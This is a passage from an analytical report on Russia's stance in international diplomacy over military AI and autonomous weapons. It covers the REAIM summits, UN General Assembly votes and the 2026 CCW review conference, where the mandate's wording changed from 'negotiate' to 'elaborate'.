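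Other parts of Russia's criticism do not match what happened in The Hague. Russia describes the summits as the work of "a group of Western States", but South Korea co-hosted the first one and China endorsed its Call to Action. Vorontsov said that the "overwhelming majority" of UN members take no part in such meetings, but about two fifths of UN members sent delegations to The Hague, and the endorsers left the Call to Action open to other states.

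In both the 2025 submission and Vorontsov's speech, Russia named itself among the major developers of AI weapons that were missing from these meetings. This seems to be the closest it has come to commenting on its exclusion. It did not mention that the hosts had chosen not to invite it in 2023, which is curious because that decision is the best evidence for its complaint.

### What Russia accepts

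Russia does not reject every form of international agreement. In the documents from 2025 and 2026, it accepts that:

- International humanitarian law applies to all weapons with AI.
- Humans are responsible for decisions to use force. The official who assigns the mission and orders the use of the weapon answers for it, and developers and manufacturers can bear responsibility as well.
- The 11 guiding principles of 2019 stand. Russia says that its own legislation fully provides for them. It also adopted a military policy on AI weapons in 2022.
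- States may exchange information about their weapons reviews and other practices, as long as this is voluntary.
- The Disarmament Commission could agree on "practical guiding principles and recommendations" for the military use of AI.

The last point is the broadest because it would cover military AI in general. Russia suggested discussing AI systems that directly support combat operations, which would presumably include AI-assisted targeting. But the Commission works by consensus, so Russia would have to approve every line, and its recommendations would not bind any state. Russia also ruled out "arbitrary" international oversight and wanted to keep human rights law and ethics out of the discussion.

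Russia has not proposed a treaty, but it has not entirely ruled one out. Zhdanova said that future work "could include the development of relevant international treaties", provided that states did not settle on "responsible behaviour" as the only basis for them.

Some Russian experts are less sure than their government about whether existing law is sufficient. Vadim Kozyulin of the foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy considers a ban impossible, but he told a Moscow seminar in April 2026 that states still needed to answer that question (PIR Center (2026)).

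### Explanations of Russia's motives

The simplest explanation is that Russia wants these weapons. Samuel Bendett, an American analyst of the Russian military, told Defense One in 2017 that the defence ministry had launched a robotics plan in 2014 and had at least ten research centres studying autonomy in warfare. The drones in Ukraine are stronger evidence, because rules on target selection would now affect weapons that Russia uses.

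In its 2026 paper, Russia predicts that the countries leading in AI would write the rules to suit themselves. If it believes this, it has a reason to oppose the rules, even though it lagged behind the United States and China in AI for years and might be expected to welcome limits on its rivals.

Others put more weight on status. They argue that Russia sees itself as a great power that others must treat as an equal, and that it resists rules a Western group has drafted without it. Bendett linked its stance to a wider preference for a world of sovereign states over one that the United States leads. Consistent with this view, Russia warns against sorting weapons into "good" and "bad" according to the politics of one group, and it objects to meetings held without it. In March 2022, shortly after the invasion, its delegation held up the expert group over procedure and complained that EU restrictions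 discriminated against it. Status also helps explain why Russia fights non-binding declarations that would barely restrict its army. But this evidence is mostly what diplomats say, and a government that only wanted to protect its weapons programme could use the same language.

The third explanation is that Russia prefers forums where it has a veto. Both forums it recommends work by consensus, and it objects to moving the talks to the General Assembly, which decides by vote. If inclusiveness mattered most to Russia, the General Assembly would be the obvious choice, since all 193 UN members belong to it, far more than have joined the CCW.

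Russia has also used its power to block consensus. In November 2024 it would not confirm the rules of procedure for the CCW's annual meeting unless the other parties restricted observers, so the meeting went ahead informally, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting made informal due to Russia’s objections to civil society* (2024). Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that two years later Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report of the CCW's review conference.

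The veto cannot fully explain Russia's position. Russia also opposes taking military AI to the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus too, on the grounds that the body is already deadlocked. And although the veto explains where Russia is willing to talk, Russia's interest in the weapons probably explains what it wants to prevent.

### How the United States and China compare

| | Russia | United States | China |
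|---|---|---|---|
| New binding rules on autonomous weapons | Opposes | Opposes | Has repeatedly supported a legal ban |
| "Responsible" military AI | Rejects the concept | Promotes it | Uses the word, but did not join the US declaration |
| 2023 REAIM Call to Action | Not invited to the summit | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| CCW expert group | Best forum | Favours it over outside talks | Best forum |

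Russia's legal position is closest to that of the United States. Mako places both among the "traditionalists", who think that existing law and national weapons reviews are enough. The United States largely wants individual states to impose their own controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Guardian.

The United States and Russia disagree about voluntary standards for military AI. In 2023 the United States launched its own political declaration on responsible military AI, and a year later 46 countries had endorsed it, but Russia had not.

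Even this difference narrowed in September 2026. In the last hours of the expert group's session, American and Russian diplomats had several safeguards removed from the draft, The Washington Post reported, citing anonymous sources and documents. They cut a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). They also cut wording that weapons should work in a "predictable and reliable" way, according to Yu's *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (2026).

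This was consistent with Russia's earlier written rejection of those concepts. The American position is harder to explain, because the Pentagon's own 2023 directive contained provisions similar to the deleted ones. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, notes that the Pentagon was revising that directive at the time. It also cites the East Asia Institute, a South Korean think tank, which attributed the American position to the Trump administration's scepticism about international oversight of AI and the Russian position to distrust of Western-led norms.

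China is further from Russia on the law than Moscow's statements suggest. At the 2017 meeting, China backed a binding ban and urged states not to "build the fence after the sheep are eaten". Officials from the two countries met in Beijing in early 2024 to discuss military AI. The Russian foreign ministry said afterwards that the meeting had "confirmed the closeness of the Russian and Chinese approaches" and that the two countries would coordinate more in the expert group. The South China Morning Post's *Russia and China compare notes on ‘military use of artificial intelligence’* reports that the Chinese statement mentioned talks on artificial intelligence, outer space and biosecurity, but not the military use of AI.

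Russia and China do agree on the forum. They held further consultations in Moscow on 20 November 2025, where Vorontsov led the Russian delegation and the expert group was again on the agenda. The Russian ministry reported "a high level of mutual understanding", according to TASS's *Russia, China hold consultations on military applications of AI*. The ministry did not announce a common position on a ban.

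## Summits and UN talks after The Hague, 2023 to 2026

After the summit in The Hague, governments discussed military AI at two more REAIM summits, where the hosts decided whom to invite, and at the United Nations, where Russia has a seat. The United States and China stopped endorsing the summit texts. The UN talks on autonomous weapons reached a decisive point in November 2026, when Russia blocked the agenda of a major conference and then kept opposing the use of the word "negotiate".

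### Seoul and A Coruña

In an internal note of 21 April 2023, *Resultaten REAIM en afronding Motie Koopmans*, Dutch foreign ministry officials described the Call to Action as a possible first step towards international agreements on military AI within existing law. They planned regional workshops to draw in more countries and hoped that the next summit, in South Korea, would move closer to international standards.

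At that summit, in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a Blueprint for Action. Like the Call to Action, it was non-binding, but it was more detailed, for instance on keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States endorsed the Blueprint, while China attended the summit but did not endorse it.

The third summit, in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026, attracted less support. Of the 85 countries that took part, 35 endorsed the declaration, including Britain, France, Germany, Ukraine and both original hosts. The United States and China attended but declined to endorse it.

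| Summit | Endorsers | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | 57 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Not invited |
| Seoul, 2024 | About 60 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 35 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

It is less clear whether South Korea and Spain invited Russia, which the organizers of the first summit had not. Either way, Russia's influence is unlikely to explain the fall in support. The United States had changed government before the A Coruña summit, and the A Coruña text was more specific than its predecessors, which may have discouraged some countries from supporting it.

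### Votes in the General Assembly

The Netherlands and South Korea also took military AI to the UN General Assembly, where they could not exclude Russia. They proposed resolution 79/239, the first on the subject, which Russia could oppose but not block.

| Vote | Subject | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/241, December 2023 | Autonomous weapons | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| Resolution 79/62, December 2024 | Autonomous weapons | 166 | 3 | 15 |
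| Resolution 79/239, December 2024 | Military AI | 159 | 2 | 5 |
| Draft of resolution 80/57, First Committee, November 2025 | Autonomous weapons | 156 | 5 | 8 |

Russia voted against all four, and only North Korea joined it in opposing resolution 79/239. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons but joined Russia in voting against the 2025 draft.

These majorities did not produce a treaty. In resolution 80/57, a large majority of the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, called on the CCW's parties to finish the text their expert group was drafting, "with a view to future negotiations". This sent the question back to the CCW, where Russia has a veto.

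### The expert group's last year

In November 2023 the CCW's parties told the expert group to "consider and formulate" the elements of an instrument by consensus, without specifying what kind of instrument it would be. Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired the group. According to *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, by the Netherlands Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament, the mandate was presented at UN consultations under that resolution as a "carefully crafted formula". It allowed countries that did and did not want a treaty to work on the same text. The group had to report by the end of 2026 to the Seventh Review Conference, where the parties would decide what to do with it.

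The parties did little at their annual meetings in the meantime. Russia's objections to observers forced the 2024 meeting into informal mode. Reaching Critical Will reported that the 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes. Delegates skipped the general debate and set the dates for 2026.

Support for a treaty grew quickly in 2026. According to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), just over 40 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft when the March session began. By the end of the week the number had passed 70, partly because a group of African states joined. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 of the 128 CCW parties among the supporters. Both organisations campaign for a treaty, but Reuters also reported that most parties wanted negotiations (*U.S. and Russia to Oppose Talks on Limiting Autonomous Weapons*, The Moscow Times, 2026).

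A senior diplomat told Reuters in September that the American position had hardened over the previous six months, and that Washington now preferred something like guidelines to a treaty. According to Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, Russia, India and Turkey were among the states that supported this. Two diplomats said Washington had formally approached at least six countries to win their backing. One of the diplomats took this as a sign that the United States was trying to reach consensus.

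The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, after the United States and Russia had obtained the late cuts to its safeguards.

### The dispute over observers

The Review Conference was due to open in Geneva on Monday 16 November, but Russia's conduct the week before suggested that the conference might make little progress. On the Thursday and Friday, the parties to two CCW protocols, on mines and on explosive remnants of war, met for their annual reviews. Both meetings ended without adopting an agenda because Russia would not agree to one unless the other parties restricted when observers could speak.

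Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, set out Russia's conditions:

- Observers would speak only in a single slot at the end of the day.
- They would have to speak "in a non-politicised manner".
- If any state complained of a breach, the whole slot would end.

The rule would also have covered campaign groups, but Russia's target was the European Union. The EU has taken part as an observer since 1995, and in recent years it has often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. A Russian representative accused the EU of abusing its status to "politicise the discussion".

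Ireland, which held the EU Council presidency, called Russia's conditions "a prospective veto" over what observers say. Germany objected that one delegation could overrule the conference president. Britain also objected to the conditions, as did the United States, even though its position on the law was close to Russia's.

Russia had little to gain in substance, because all 27 EU members are parties to the CCW and can condemn the war in their own speeches. But the dispute used up time at a conference that had only five days.

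Russia blocked the agenda on Monday, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) and NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reported. The parties therefore continued the talks informally, without the EU or other observers, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026), which draws on reporting by Politico.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

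Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that the parties negotiate a legally binding protocol on autonomous weapons by 2028. Early in the week, a clear majority backed the proposal, and a dozen states and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted the negotiations finished within a year.

The fullest account of what happened next comes from Magnus Løvold, whose newsletter belongs to Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. Løvold described these stages:

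| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, in square brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that would presumably be a protocol, then one with binding and non-binding "elements" |
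| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Square brackets mark wording that the parties have not agreed on. The "framework protocol" seems to have confused almost everyone, since the CCW is itself a framework to which countries add protocols.

The largest concession came before the final change of verb. By 2:00, the text no longer required a binding result, so the parties could have "negotiated" voluntary guidelines under it. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". A story delegates told in the corridors would explain this. The head of the Russian delegation had reportedly insisted that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. If so, redrafting around the word would not have helped.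 The claim could also have been a bargaining tactic.

News agencies confirm the beginning and end of this account. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports both the seven-country proposal and the final agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julian Thöni, told AFP that some countries, which he did not name, had objected to "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Politico also reported that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week, according to Stanciuc. The details of the intermediate drafts and their times come mostly from Løvold, who was reporting on a closed meeting.

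Negotiators announced the deal at 4:30 on Saturday morning. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but also spoke of a glass "half full or half empty". Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

The expert group's task has become more definite with each mandate since 2021, when the parties told it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they asked it to elaborate elements of an instrument, and in 2026 an instrument. Thöni expects the parties to work out which weapons the law already forbids and which they can regulate. This is still far from what the majority wanted, because the instrument may turn out to be optional and any party can block it in 2028.

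### What the other powers wanted

NPR reported that the United States proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines. The United States could keep the result voluntary but had to accept a two-year deadline.

Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey, the United States and Israel had also resisted binding rules. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. A Brazilian diplomat said Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria gave way in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. With so many governments reluctant, a treaty would have been hard to reach even if Russia had dropped its objections, though Russia seems to have been the last to resist the word "negotiate".

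China's position is harder to establish. The agencies, NPR and Løvold do not report what China asked for that week, and Reuters did not list it among the opponents of negotiations. China has repeatedly supported a legal ban, but that does not show how hard it pushed for this mandate.

The same accounts do not cover Ukraine's demands. Its endorsement in A Coruña created no binding commitments. Ukraine probably has reasons both to support and to oppose binding rules, since Russian drones that choose their own targets have killed its civilians and its own forces are testing similar technology.

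### What excluding Russia cost

The main argument against leaving Russia out in 2023 is that rules do not restrain a state that has not accepted them. Dutch officials took a similar view of treaties in the April 2023 note, writing that binding agreements on autonomous weapons and other military AI make sense only if enough countries support them. They did not say whether those countries had to include Russia. But Russia is fighting the war in which these weapons are developing fastest, and a text that does not affect its conduct leaves out many of the people the rules should protect.

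However, the Geneva talks suggest that inviting Russia to the two-day summit in The Hague would not have changed its position. Russia has taken part in the Geneva expert group from the start, with a veto, and has opposed new binding rules there since 2017, years before it was left out of the summit.

Russia might have endorsed a version of the Call to Action, since the text is non-binding and includes some principles Russia accepts, such as human responsibility for the use of force. Russia's criticism of REAIM came after the summit, so its exclusion may have contributed. The criticism also fits Russia's older suspicion of rules that Western countries draft, and there is no way to separate the two influences.

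In practice, leaving Russia out mattered more for AI-assisted targeting than for autonomous weapons, because talks on autonomous weapons continued in Geneva. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs noted in April 2023 that REAIM also covered decision support, data analysis and cyber defence, which go beyond the Geneva expert group's mandate. A Russian delegation in The Hague would have heard other armed forces discuss how they check targets suggested by software, and those forces could have asked how Russia checks them.

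### What excluding Russia gained

Part of the case for excluding Russia is the moral argument that a state accused of grave violations of the law of war should not help write new norms for war, and that an endorsement would have let Russia call itself a responsible user of AI while it bombed Ukrainian cities. Russia's presence might also have kept other governments away or turned the summit into an argument about the invasion.

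This is a reasonable ground for refusing Russia a platform but a poor general rule for making laws, because governments often need arms control agreements most with the states they trust least. The hosts never explained what conduct disqualifies a country, which leaves them open to Russia's complaint that a small group decides who counts as responsible.

The other argument is that Russia obstructs meetings. In The Hague, it could have made hostile speeches and pressed for weaker wording, but it could not have prevented the others from issuing a statement. The events in Geneva seem to support the argument strongly, since two meetings had no agenda, a conference had to go informal, and a mandate's main verb was removed at three in the morning. But Russia could obstruct those meetings because the CCW works by consensus. REAIM had no such rule, and countries that disliked the text could decline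 to endorse it, as Israel did in 2023 and China did in 2024.

The experience in Geneva therefore supports abandoning the consensus rule more than excluding Russia. Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, wants Norway and other countries to prepare a "parallel process" outside the CCW, modelled on the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions, which willing countries negotiated without giving the major military powers a veto. The landmine treaty also shows the risk of this approach. Russia never joined it, and in 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to leave because of the threat from Russia.

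The summits and the UN talks are only partly comparable. Endorsing a REAIM text commits a government to very little, so the 57 endorsements in The Hague do not show that a forum without Russia can agree on difficult issues. Taking part in the summits also did not make governments more willing to accept binding rules. The United States endorsed the 2023 and 2024 texts, then asked in Geneva for five years of talks on voluntary guidelines. South Korea co-hosted the first summit and hosted the second, yet the EU diplomats named it among the countries that had resisted binding rules.
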